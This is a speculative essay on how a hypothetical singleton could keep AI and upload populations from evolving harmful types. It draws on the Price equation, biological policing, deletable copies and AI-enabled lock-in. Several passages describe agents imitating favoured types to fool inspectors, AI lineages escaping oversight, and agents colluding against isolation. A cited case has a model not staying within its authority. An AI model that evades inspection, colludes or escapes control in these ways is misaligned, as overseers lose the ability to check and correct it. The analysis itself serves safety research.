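Somebody also has to choose what to protect. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that goods that many people value on moral grounds are most likely to be funded when power is widely spread and a government can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. This suggests letting voters set the aims and the tax rate while inspectors decide individual cases. The singleton would need a rule about how copies vote before the first election, because otherwise an upload could outvote everyone else by running a billion copies of itself.

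*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists funding oversight among the purposes of an AI tax. Such a tax could pay the inspectors, but if their budget rose and fell with the productive agents' gains, the inspectors would have a reason to let those gains grow.

### When agents imitate the favoured type

In the half-and-half economy, a productive agent that passes as eudaemonic avoids the tax and collects the subsidy. It grows by 24 per cent a year, while genuine eudaemonic agents grow by 16. The gap is 8 percentage points, the same as before the tax. If nobody could recognise imitators, selection would start again inside the protected group.

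Suppose inspectors catch an imitator with probability p each year and confiscate a fraction f of what it owns. Imitation stops paying when

1.24(1 − pf) < 1.16

so pf must be above about 6.5 per cent. If inspectors catch a quarter of imitators each year, they have to take about 26 per cent of an offender's holdings. If they catch only 5 per cent, even total confiscation isn't enough. Imitation would also stop paying if the disguise itself reduced the imitator's growth by 8 points, for example because it had to spend its afternoons at concerts.

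Heavy penalties make mistakes more harmful. If 1 recipient in 100 is an imitator, and the test catches a quarter of imitators but wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine agents, then among 10,000 recipients it flags 25 imitators and 198 genuine agents. About eight in nine of those flagged would be genuine, so inspectors would need a slower and more reliable examination before they took anything.

Rules that penalise a trait by its outward signs can favour whatever hides those signs best. In parts of Asia, farmers have responded to African swine fever by removing only the pigs that look ill, instead of slaughtering the whole herd. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* warns that this gives an advantage to strains with mild or unusual symptoms, because pigs infected with them stay in the herd and keep shedding virus. Similarly, if inspectors used behaviour to identify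 and penalise joyless AI agents, they could end up with agents that are very good at seeming to enjoy themselves.

Imitators can also arise within the favoured group. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a computer model in which parasites arise when ordinary replicators lose part of their copying program. The parasites keep the features that other replicators use to recognise their own kind, so they may get past their defences. Similarly, an upload that had registered as eudaemonic could gradually outsource its inner life while keeping its name, memories and way of talking. Permanent registration would protect such an upload, whereas requiring it to pass new examinations to stay registered would at least force it to keep appearing eudaemonic.

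The examination would have to change too. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes treatments in which doctors give drugs in a planned order, so that a population that becomes resistant to one drug is more vulnerable to the next. The doctors revise the plan as the population evolves. Inspectors could rotate their tests in the same way if they could find pairs of tests in which the disguise that gets an agent past one makes it easier to detect with the other. Nobody has shown that such pairs exist for consciousness.

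Several offices with different methods would also be harder to fool than a single one. Boudry makes a related point about markets in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He argues that many breeders with different tastes make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dog owners bred dogs in many directions. A singleton that replaced all those preferences with one official definition would lose some of this protection.

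### Controlling replication as well

Müller and colleagues would restrict copying, control what one version of a model passes on to the next, and change the incentives so that systems gain nothing by deceiving people or escaping their control. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they would require human approval before a system is deployed or hosts itself. They would also review where adapters (small add-ons that alter a model) and merged models come from, and use routine tests to penalise deception. Licences, staged releases and audits would support these measures.

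Bostrom would let variants arise but make sure that harmful ones gain no advantage. Müller and colleagues also want to change which traits bring an advantage, but they put more weight on controlling which systems may reproduce at all. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that this control must be centralised, which on a global scale would require something close to a singleton, at least for AI.

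The two proposals also guard against different losses. An honest, obedient system with no inner life would pass every test for deception, and people might approve a billion copies of it. Müller and colleagues' measures could therefore succeed completely and still allow the rich economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom's taxes are meant to prevent that outcome, but they do nothing about a system that hides from the tax authorities.

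Bostrom's subsidies depend on some control over copying. He notes that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads reproduce freely would quickly go bankrupt. If the fund grew by 16 per cent a year while the number of recipients doubled every month, the payment to each would fall by a factor of about 3,500 within the year. The singleton would have to limit copying among the agents it wanted to protect, or pay each original recipient a fixed share to divide among its copies.

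The rules would also have to cover systems after their release. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that a firm may select a system for docility, but platforms may then select it for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry replies that people still do the selecting in all these cases, so blind evolution is not to blame. A regulator would need to act either way, because a tax on developers has little effect on what other people do with a model they have already downloaded. The two sides nearly agree about agents that copy themselves in the wild, and Boudry thinks a ban on them is probably right.

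### How small the enforcer can be

To run the tax in the illustration, a singleton would have to prevent theft, know what agents own, collect money from those who refuse to pay, examine at least a sample of the recipients and limit how much total payments grow when recipients are copied. It would not need to choose anyone's job, approve new art or design minds. Bostrom even suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

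He also says that a singleton need not forbid experiments, because it could intervene later if one turned out badly. How long it could wait depends on the speed of growth. At the illustration's yearly rates and without a tax, a productive type would take about 67 years to grow from 1 per cent of the total to half. If those rates were daily, it would take about 67 days, and an enforcer that reviewed the economy once a year would find out too late.

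Classifying AI systems is the hardest part of this to do without intrusion. A tax on electricity or tokens requires little more than a meter, but a meter can't be used to distinguish conscious agents from mindless ones. Inspectors who could read the agents' minds might be able to distinguish them, but few people would want any government to have that power.

Payments by descent would avoid some of this. The singleton could give every person alive at its founding an equal, permanent share of the revenue, which their descendants or copies would divide. It would not have to judge who was happy. But it would need reliable records of descent, and the payments would continue even if the heirs gradually gave up everything their ancestors had valued.

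### Signs that the rules are failing

Inspectors could examine a random sample of recipients much more thoroughly than the routine test does. If the routine test keeps passing 99 per cent of recipients while the share that fails the thorough examination rises each year, imitators are spreading.

Officials can also check the eudaemonic share against the tax formula. For given growth rates, a tax at rate τ should hold that share at 0.20τ/(0.20 − 0.12), or a quarter if the tax is 10 per cent. If the verified share settles well below that, either the growth rates have changed or the money is going to someone else. Officials should count only agents that have passed the thorough examination, because including imitators would make the share look larger than it is.

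Tax avoidance would show up as a mismatch between taxed gains and physical activity. If reported gains fall while data centres use more electricity every year, owners may have reclassified or hidden their systems, though a fall in the price of what the systems produce could cause the same pattern.

Officials should also watch payments per recipient. If the fund grows but the payment to each agent shrinks, recipients are multiplying faster than the rules allowed for. A series of exemptions for the largest taxpayers, even if each has a plausible economic reason, could mean that the agents the tax was meant to restrain have begun to write the tax law.

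## Preventing selection from starting again inside

Taxes and bans can change which agents spread under a singleton, but someone has to enforce them. A singleton that governed billions of fast-copying agents would need a very large staff, probably mostly AI systems, and its offices could compete for budgets and computing power much as firms do. If an inspection office gets more staff whenever it reports more problems, offices that look for trivial problems will outgrow the rest. Bostrom recognises that a stable singleton would have to run its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise from within, as well as having no outside rivals.

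### Selection on two levels

The Price equation can show whether an AI lineage changes because some versions leave more descendants or because developers retrain them. It can also separate selection between groups from selection inside them. Suppose a population consists of groups, such as firms or states, and each agent has a trait z, such as how reliably it keeps the rules. Its fitness w is the number of copies or successors it leaves. The average trait then changes by

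Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov(w, z)]/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

W and Z are the averages of w and z within a group, w̄ is the average fitness of all agents, and groups count in proportion to their size.

- Cov(W, Z)/w̄ is selection between groups. It is positive if groups with more reliable members grow faster.
- E[Cov(w, z)]/w̄ is selection within groups, the covariance of fitness and trait inside each group, averaged over all groups. It is negative if unreliable agents usually leave more copies than the reliable agents around them.
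- E(wΔz)/w̄ is the change between an agent and its successors, whether through copying errors, learning or retraining.

This is a standard result. *Price's equation made clear* stresses that group selection is a component of ordinary natural selection, not an extra force. Gardner (2015) uses the same division in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* and treats a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members.

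An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of selection can have opposite effects. Two groups of 100 agents contain rule-keepers and rule-breakers. Everyone benefits from living among rule-keepers, so a rule-breaker leaves 1 + p copies, where p is the fraction of rule-keepers in its group. A rule-keeper leaves 0.2 fewer copies than a rule-breaker in the same group, because keeping the rules takes effort. The last row of the table shows the same 200 agents in a single group.

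| | Keepers and breakers before | Keepers and breakers after | Keepers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 and 20 | 128 and 36 | 80% → 78% |
| Group B | 20 and 80 | 20 and 96 | 20% → 17% |
| A and B together | 100 and 100 | 148 and 132 | 50% → 53% |
| All in one group | 100 and 100 | 130 and 150 | 50% → 46% |

Rule-keepers' share falls inside both groups but rises overall, because group A grows faster than group B. Selection between the groups adds 5.1 percentage points to their overall share, and selection within them subtracts 2.3. In the single group, selection between groups is zero, since a covariance needs at least two groups that differ. Selection within the group therefore subtracts 3.6 points with nothing to offset it. If nothing else changes, rule-keepers make up less than a tenth of the single group after 13 generations, and the group's growth has fallen from 40 to 8 per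 cent a generation.

Bostrom wants a singleton to remove selection between top-level powers because it penalises any power that protects eudaemonic life. But the same kind of selection also favours powers that keep their own members in order. A singleton has no rival powers and so isn't under that pressure, which means its internal order can come only from design.

A multipolar world would not reliably provide this order either. If groups A and B stayed separate, A would soon make up almost the whole population, and selection inside it would decide the outcome. Competition between groups keeps their members in order only if new groups keep forming and badly ordered ones keep failing. In a world with three or four great powers, groups would rarely form or fail, and each failure could be a catastrophe.

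### One planet is not a population

Biologists had a similar argument about the Earth. The chemist James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the planet habitable by regulating its temperature and chemistry. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced such regulation as an adaptation of the whole planet, because that would have required many rival planets, with the bad regulators dying out and the good ones leaving offspring. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about ecosystems, which could be units of selection only if there were a population of them with heritable differences.

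The objection leaves open the possibility that a single system could be stable. Watson and colleagues say that without selection at the level of the ecosystem, evolution seems as likely to make the system more fragile as more resilient. A singleton has an advantage over a planet because its designers can foresee some problems and correct others, but they can't try out many world constitutions and keep the ones that last.

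They could, however, create groups inside the singleton and select among them. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment that works this way. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent marker. The green bacteria happened to grow slightly faster. Every 48 hours, 30 communities each founded two new ones and the other 30 died. When the researchers chose the survivors at random, green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mixture, the mixed communities persisted, even though green bacteria still grew faster inside each well.

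The geneticist William Muir bred hens by choosing whole cages that did well instead of the best individual layers, which may do well by bullying their neighbours. The yearly death rate in his crowded cages fell from 68 per cent to 9 per cent in two generations.

A singleton could likewise compare teams, cities or entire departments and replace the ones with the worst internal order. It would need a good way to measure that order, which is much harder to measure than the colour of a well. The researchers were also not part of the populations they selected among, whereas the office that decides which of a singleton's offices survive is one of those offices, and no one compares it with rivals in order to replace it.

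### How bodies and colonies keep order

Gardner argues that even where many groups compete, they will look designed for success only if there is almost no selection inside them. Either the members must be nearly identical or something must stop them from competing. Animals and insect colonies use both approaches, and most of their methods have some counterpart in AI.

Nearly all of the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body carry the same genes because they come from one fertilised egg, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. A singleton could likewise start its whole staff from one tested model, much as AI companies already run many copies of the same model. Starting from one cell also helps remove bad faults over generations. A child that develops from a faulty cell has the fault in every cell of its body, so bad faults tend to die out with the children who carry them.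 A singleton has no children, but it could get part of this benefit by regularly replacing its staff with fresh copies of an original that it had checked again.

Early in life, most animals also set aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm. However often a skin cell divides, none of its descendants will reach the next generation. A singleton could copy this by keeping the models that do its work separate from the models that engineers use to build successors. An AI tax inspector that learned to accept bribes would then not pass that behavior on to later models. It would not pass on its useful experience either, and developers will want to use that experience because records of real work are good training data.

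When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of the two versions of a gene normally has an even chance of getting into any one of them. With even chances, neither version can spread by keeping the other out, so genes spread mainly by helping the body. One of the few exceptions is the t haplotype in mice, a stretch of linked genes that disables sperm not carrying it. A male with one copy can pass it to more than 90 per cent of his young, so it spreads even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. In a singleton, the nearest counterpart to even chances would be a fixed or random rule for sharing computing power among similar offices. Offices would then gain nothing by lobbying for more, but the singleton couldn't give more to those that did better work.

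The remaining method is policing. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She shares half her genes with her own sons and a quarter with the queen's. With the sons of other workers, if the queen has mated with k males, she shares on average

1/8 + 1/(4k)

If a queen mates with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15, well below her relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons. Each worker therefore gains by laying eggs, and also by eating other workers' eggs so that the queen's sons can take their place. The biologists Kirk Visscher and Francis Ratnieks found that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, but that only about 1 adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. If the eggs are otherwise equally healthy, a worker's egg is about 75 times less likely to survive than a queen's. This policing also discourages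 workers from laying. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006, and found that fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective.

AI systems could also police each other. Bees recognise a worker's egg by its scent, and signed records of descent would identify an unauthorised copy more reliably. Motivating the inspectors is harder. Bees have a motive to police because of how they are related to each other, but an AI inspector would need some other reason to report a violation. If the singleton pays inspectors for each violation they report, they benefit when violations continue.

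The formula also suggests that inspectors should come from a different lineage from the agents they inspect. If a queen mates only once (k = 1), a worker shares more genes with other workers' sons (0.375) than with the queen's, so she has no genetic reason to remove other workers' eggs. An AI system that favoured its own lineage might be just as lenient towards copies of itself. Hendrycks adds that a coalition of AI systems can restrain its members only while no one member is stronger than all the others together, and that the coalition might collude against people.

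### Cancer

These defences fail often enough that about one person in five develops cancer. As Rainey explains, mutations can make a cell unresponsive to the body's signals to stop dividing. Its descendants multiply unchecked, although this harms the body they depend on.

Most cancers need several mutations, because the body has several safeguards. These safeguards protect less than they seem to, because selection can multiply the cells that have lost one before they lose the next. As an invented example, suppose each copy of an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of losing each of two safeguards. Among a million copies, the chance that any loses both at once is about one in a million. But if a copy that has lost one safeguard can multiply to a million before anyone notices, the chance that at least one of its descendants loses the other is about 63 per cent. Catching the first small increase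 in copying therefore matters more than adding another safeguard.

Large animals evolved their defences against cancer through selection between bodies. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person, any of which could turn cancerous, but elephants don't seem to get more cancer. They have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, where people have one. Ancestors without such defences died of cancer more often and left fewer young. A singleton would be larger than any earlier organisation, so it would have no ancestors of its own size whose failures had shaped its defences.

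A tumour usually dies with its host, but a few cancers can spread to new hosts. One passes between dogs during mating, another between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and others infect shellfish. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) uses these transmissible cancers to show that a lineage can arise inside an organism, escape its control and go on evolving by itself. A lineage of AI agents that broke away from a singleton's staff could likewise keep running on computers that the singleton did not monitor. If the lineage became strong enough to defend those computers, the world would again have two top-level powers.

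### Copies that accept deletion

Software minds might suppress internal competition more thoroughly than any animal does, because they could agree to die for the group. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines superorganisms, which are groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

The group first saves an upload's state when the upload is rested and at its most productive. For each short task, the group starts a copy from that state and deletes it when the task is done. No copy works while tired or bored, and Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

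The same method could keep the copies loyal. Examiners would test the saved version in staged situations, inspect its software and copy it only if it passed. Each copy would agree to deletion after a limited time, before experience could change its values. Shulman suggests that billions of such copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with as many as one official for every other resident.

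Shulman gives reasons why some people might accept deletion. If what matters is that a very similar mind continues, deletion resembles forgetting a single evening. He cites a survey in which philosophers were asked whether a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey concerned a person's successor, not a sibling copy that carries on while the person is deleted. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

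In the Price equation, selection within a group requires differences among its members, so it can't occur among identical copies. Deleting the copies early also keeps their values from changing much. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming disloyal during a day's work. Among a million copies, about 100 would turn disloyal each day, and the nightly reset would remove them. Without resets, about 36,000 would be disloyal after a year, and they would have had plenty of time to find one another.

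This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Identical minds may not, since an argument or a bribe that wins over one will probably win over the others in the same situation. Resets also don't erase the files, so an official who starts every morning from the same saved state still has to read what yesterday's copy wrote. Those notes can change from day to day, and if offices copy the notes of whichever colleague gets the largest budget, selection can act on them.

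The superorganism may even run a selection process on purpose. Shulman expects it to try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Loyalty could then decline over the generations, just as restraint could decline in a laboratory that keeps only its most useful AI systems.

Competition would tend to create superorganisms. Shulman argues that if uploads could multiply until wages barely covered their computing, a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid uploads that wanted to live for themselves. War might also favour superorganisms, because losing 90 per cent of its members would be no worse to such a group than ordinary deletion, provided it could replace them. A singleton staffed by superorganisms would therefore give power to the kind of minds that Bostrom fears unregulated competition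 would produce. Shulman thinks superorganisms could make a singleton easier to form and so end the competition, but could also enforce a permanent totalitarian regime.

One of Shulman's proposals avoids the weakness of identical inspectors. Rival superorganisms would send out joint teams with members from each lineage. Any member could raise the alarm independently. The team could send only short, public messages, which would make secret codes difficult. Regular resets would stop the team from carrying home what it had learned about the country it inspected. He designed these teams to enforce treaties, but a singleton could also use them to inspect its own departments.

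In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values are worth the effort of maintaining them on a large scale. Successful organisms and organisations share values closely in small units, such as a brain or a team, but much less in a nation. Parts that do different work adapt to it and become less alike, and finding and correcting every difference may take a lot of resources. Short-lived copies of one mind would also innovate less, because there may be no easy way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into a single template. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of coordination. Uploads could even agree before being copied that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for computing.

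Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that markets would produce world-spanning superorganisms, but weaker against a singleton, which could survive with an inefficient staff because no rival would overtake it. But his point about specialists still applies. A singleton that resets its officials every night will be slow to learn about the agents it governs, which will not be resetting themselves.

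### Exact copies that learn

A singleton can make copying errors as rare as it likes. Suppose it stores three copies of a file and accepts whatever at least two of them contain. If each copy gets a given digit wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is one in a million, this is about 3 in 10¹². A model with a trillion parameters of 16 binary digits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ digits, so about 48 of them would still be wrong, which may be too many. With five copies, the failure rate falls to about 1 in 10¹⁷, and the chance of even one wrong digit in the whole file is about 1 in 6,000.

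The errors have to be independent, though. A fault in the program that compares the copies could damage all of them, and so could an official with access to every storage site.

Error correction also does nothing about changes that occur after copying. Suppose a singleton makes two perfect copies of an official and sends one to regulate mining and the other to regulate hospitals. They will soon have different memories, habits and contacts. Checking their files would reveal these changes but not whether they were harmful.

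Learning can be a form of selection. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* applies the Price equation to changes in one individual's behaviour by treating the individual as its own offspring. Behaviour that brings good results becomes more common. An official whose rewards depend on the size of its budget could therefore learn to seek larger budgets even if nobody copied it.

In Bostrom's safety pacts, an upload could trust a copy of itself, made just before a change to its mind, to decide within a set period whether the change was harmful and undo it if so. A singleton could require the same of its staff. The copy would know the original's values better than any outside inspector, but it might not understand a mind that had become much more capable than its own. A short trial period would also miss slow changes. Each of ten successive changes could look acceptable to the copy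 made just before it, even if together they added up to something the first version would have rejected. The overseers should therefore include a copy made before the first change.

### Aims that change as they are passed down

A singleton's aims can be lost even if every agent works honestly. Hendrycks describes how goals become distorted when an agent delegates them. The agent has to break a large goal into smaller ones, and these may not add up to the original. The agents that receive them also have aims of their own, such as keeping their positions. In his example from 2010, two US government agencies worked against each other while doing their jobs. The Department of Agriculture was running a campaign to make Americans eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat.

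Small distortions add up as aims pass down a hierarchy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each official's aims correlate at 0.95 with those of the official above, and that the distortions at different levels are independent. After ten levels, the correlation with the original aims is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Auditors could help by comparing the work at the bottom directly with the original instructions, because a supervisor who checks only the level below may find nothing wrong.

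This distortion becomes selection when offices last or grow because of how they have changed. Hendrycks points out that departments in large companies have an incentive to make the rest of the company depend on them. If the departments that are hardest to close survive each round of cuts, and new departments imitate them, the organisation fills up with departments that are hard to close.

Agents can also produce a result that none of them wants. Hendrycks cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of a city where every resident is content to live in a mixed neighbourhood, but their separate choices of where to live leave the city sharply segregated. Testing agents one at a time would not predict this. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack described agents of a single company that were supposed to work in isolation but communicated and acted together. A singleton would have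 to test its agents in large groups, under conditions close to their real work.

### When organisations start to reproduce

Selection could also begin among organisations that had never reproduced before. Rainey studies transitions in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Animals evolved from single-celled organisms in this way, and two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cells of plants and animals.

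Rainey thinks AI could make businesses into such units. Businesses vary and compete now, but they rarely have offspring that closely resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were all stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people around it. The market would then favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most faithful copies. He expects that companies would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system. This could happen without any AI wanting anything, and every step could be legal.

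A singleton could permit all of this and still keep its power. Tests of individual agents would not reveal the problem, because the business spreads as a whole. The singleton's officials would have to keep records of descent for organisations as well as AI systems, and look for signs that businesses with a common origin were spreading while the people in them had less and less freedom to change how they worked.

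Rainey also warns that parts lose much of their independence in every such transition, and that the founding partner does not always end up in charge. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. If people and AI systems merged in a similar way, people might end up in the mitochondrion's role even though they had created the AI systems.

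One reason not to model the singleton itself on a body is that a body controls internal competition by leaving its cells almost no life of their own. Many of them destroy themselves when it signals them to. A singleton that treated its subjects this way would leave little room for selection, but also little of what it was meant to protect. A singleton could instead reserve the strictest controls, such as identical copies, resets and separate breeding lines, for the AI systems that hold its weapons, audit its accounts and authorise copying, provided those systems had no experiences that such treatment would harm. Everyone else could still compete, for example with songs, theories or restaurants, as long as winning did not give them control over those systems.

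## Keeping rulers and aims stable over time

Strict controls on the AI systems that hold a singleton's weapons help only while someone enforces them. If the singleton broke up, its successor states would compete and selection among them would resume. The singleton could also survive but change its aims and stop protecting eudaemonic agents. No government has come close to lasting forever, but Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to prevent challenges from inside.

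### Why past regimes ended

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifetimes of empires over more than three thousand years fit an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's chance of collapsing in the next year was the same at any age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) covered a larger set of premodern states and found that the risk of collapse rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off. Neither study found that the risk fell with age, so a singleton's survival for 500 years would give little reason to think it had become safer.

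The website Resilience mentions another study, in which states lasted 201 years on average. If a state's risk of ending is constant, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year and a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 7,000 times lower than that of the average state.

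Having no rivals may protect a singleton less than one would expect, because it could still collapse from within. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming states in the Old World. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapse from within, and their neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but they don't last correspondingly long because they all eventually collapse from within. Their populations grow until too many people are competing for too few elite positions. A singleton that limited copying might avoid this problem, but the model shows how a state that escapes one cause of collapse can still fall to another. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler makes a similar point, saying that droughts and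 other catastrophes are often only triggers.

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan develops this idea in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, and he previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005). He argues that a totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime must either let potential successors learn from those countries, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. The historian Stephen Kotkin similarly says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an autocracy needs engineers to compete as a great power but can't easily stop educated people from having political opinions.

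A world government would have no such problem, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admits that this involves a lot of guesswork (Econlib, 2008). He seems to think that outside influence matters mainly among the elite. In Econlib's *The theory and practice of oligarchical collectivism*, a commentary on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he doubts that letting ordinary citizens meet foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian regime.

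Rulers change much more often than regimes do. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors had a half-life of 10 years, which makes the average reign about 14 years. According to Washington State University, Chinese dynasties lasted at most around 300 years, long enough for about 20 successions. If each succession had, say, a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a ruler who abandons the founder's aims, those aims would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving all 20. The risk at each succession would have to be about 1 in 1,000 for the aims to have an even chance of surviving 10,000 years.

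The struggle for power may have little to do with the regime's aims. After Stalin and Mao died, the more reform-minded Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping won power in the Soviet Union and China. Torigian (2023) discusses how they won in *A Hard Act to Follow*. His book on the two struggles attributes their victories more to prestige, manipulation and coercion than to the appeal of their policies. If he is right, a regime's new direction can depend on which contender has the generals' respect.

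Even without a struggle, a regime attracts different people once it is secure. In another post in the Econlib series, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty believers who enjoy risk, while stable regimes attract cautious opportunists. A singleton founded by the winner of an AI race might likewise be run by very different people two generations later.

| Cause of collapse or change | Past example | Under a singleton |
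|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | Disappears, unless a colony or breakaway group becomes a rival |
| Outside example | Soviet party members saw that people elsewhere were richer | Disappears, apart from records of earlier societies |
| Death and succession | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | Remains under human rulers, and may return whenever one AI model replaces another |
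| Elite splits | Rival leaders' struggles after both deaths | Remain, unless AI systems replace the elite |
| Revolt | The Russian Revolution | Remains possible, but is harder against an army and police force of loyal machines |
| Technology that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Remains for as long as technology changes |

### How AI could make a government permanent

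Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove the remaining causes of instability. They claim that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

The argument begins with storing the singleton's aims. A written constitution is a poor record of what its founders wanted, since after they die nobody can ask them about technologies they never imagined. A singleton could instead store whole minds, either uploads of its founders or AI systems that had spent years discussing hard cases with them. When a new question arose, officials would start a fresh copy and ask it. With error correction and copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate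 act could destroy the record. This step assumes that the founders have aims definite enough to store, and that a stored mind's answers in an unfamiliar world would still express those aims.

AI officials would then carry out the aims. Governments have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers with interests of their own, who can stage a coup or stand aside while others do. If machines that shared the singleton's aims did all the essential work, no group of human supporters could bring it down by withdrawing their support. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could free a would-be ruler from needing other people's cooperation. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers how institutions run by AI could keep their character over very long periods.

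AI officials also wouldn't age. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist regimes, but they also cite an analysis by Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both can be true because most dictators lose power in other ways before they die of old age. An AI system would gain more from not ageing than a human ruler, who would still need protection from colleagues, but only if nobody ever had reason to replace the system with a newer model.

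The last step requires a singleton with no military or economic rival, which could then use its advantage to prevent rivals from arising. In principle, it could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, though Finnveden and colleagues think this goes far beyond what stability requires. A less extreme option is to assign each person a human-level AI system that watches them all the time. By the estimates Finnveden and colleagues use, renting enough chips to match a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Watching 8 billion people would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price of computing fell sixfold each decade, the slow end of the historical range they give, the cost would be about $20 trillion a year after 20 years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the singleton could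 stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending civilisation for good, which would give a civilisation about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them for a million years. Machines should survive such disasters better than people, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun.

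A singleton would not need all these protections at the start. It could begin with enough to last a few decades and use that time to work out how to last a few centuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of failure is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance of lasting for ever is then about 81 per cent, because the later risks shrink so quickly that they add little. With a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the singleton would have an even chance of failing within about 6,900 years. No past state is known to have reduced its own risk in this way, so the case for permanence depends on AI doing something that human institutions could not.

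### Whether AI can keep an aim

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing information and suppressing rivals. They are less sure that AI systems can be given the intended aims and will keep them, though the rest of the argument depends on this. If an AI official's aims are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as people's seem not to be, anything it learns while working could change them.

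On one view, a singleton would find it easier than AI companies do to keep AI systems obedient. It would need AI officials only about as capable as people, and could ban more capable systems whose aims it could not check. With no competitors, it could also spend years studying each system before trusting it. But it would have these advantages only once it was secure. A project in a close race would have to rely on AI systems to win before it had time for such checks, and those systems might then design the checks. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authority, suggests that developers were far from ensuring obedience for even a single year.

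Even if the first officials have the right aims, those that stay in office longest would learn the most and so be the most likely to change. Finnveden and colleagues propose that less experienced copies of them supervise them and veto anything dangerous. For important decisions, the singleton would start many fresh copies of a stored judge, give each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let them debate. If the copies still disagreed, the singleton could choose an option that was safe under every interpretation, even if it was not the best.

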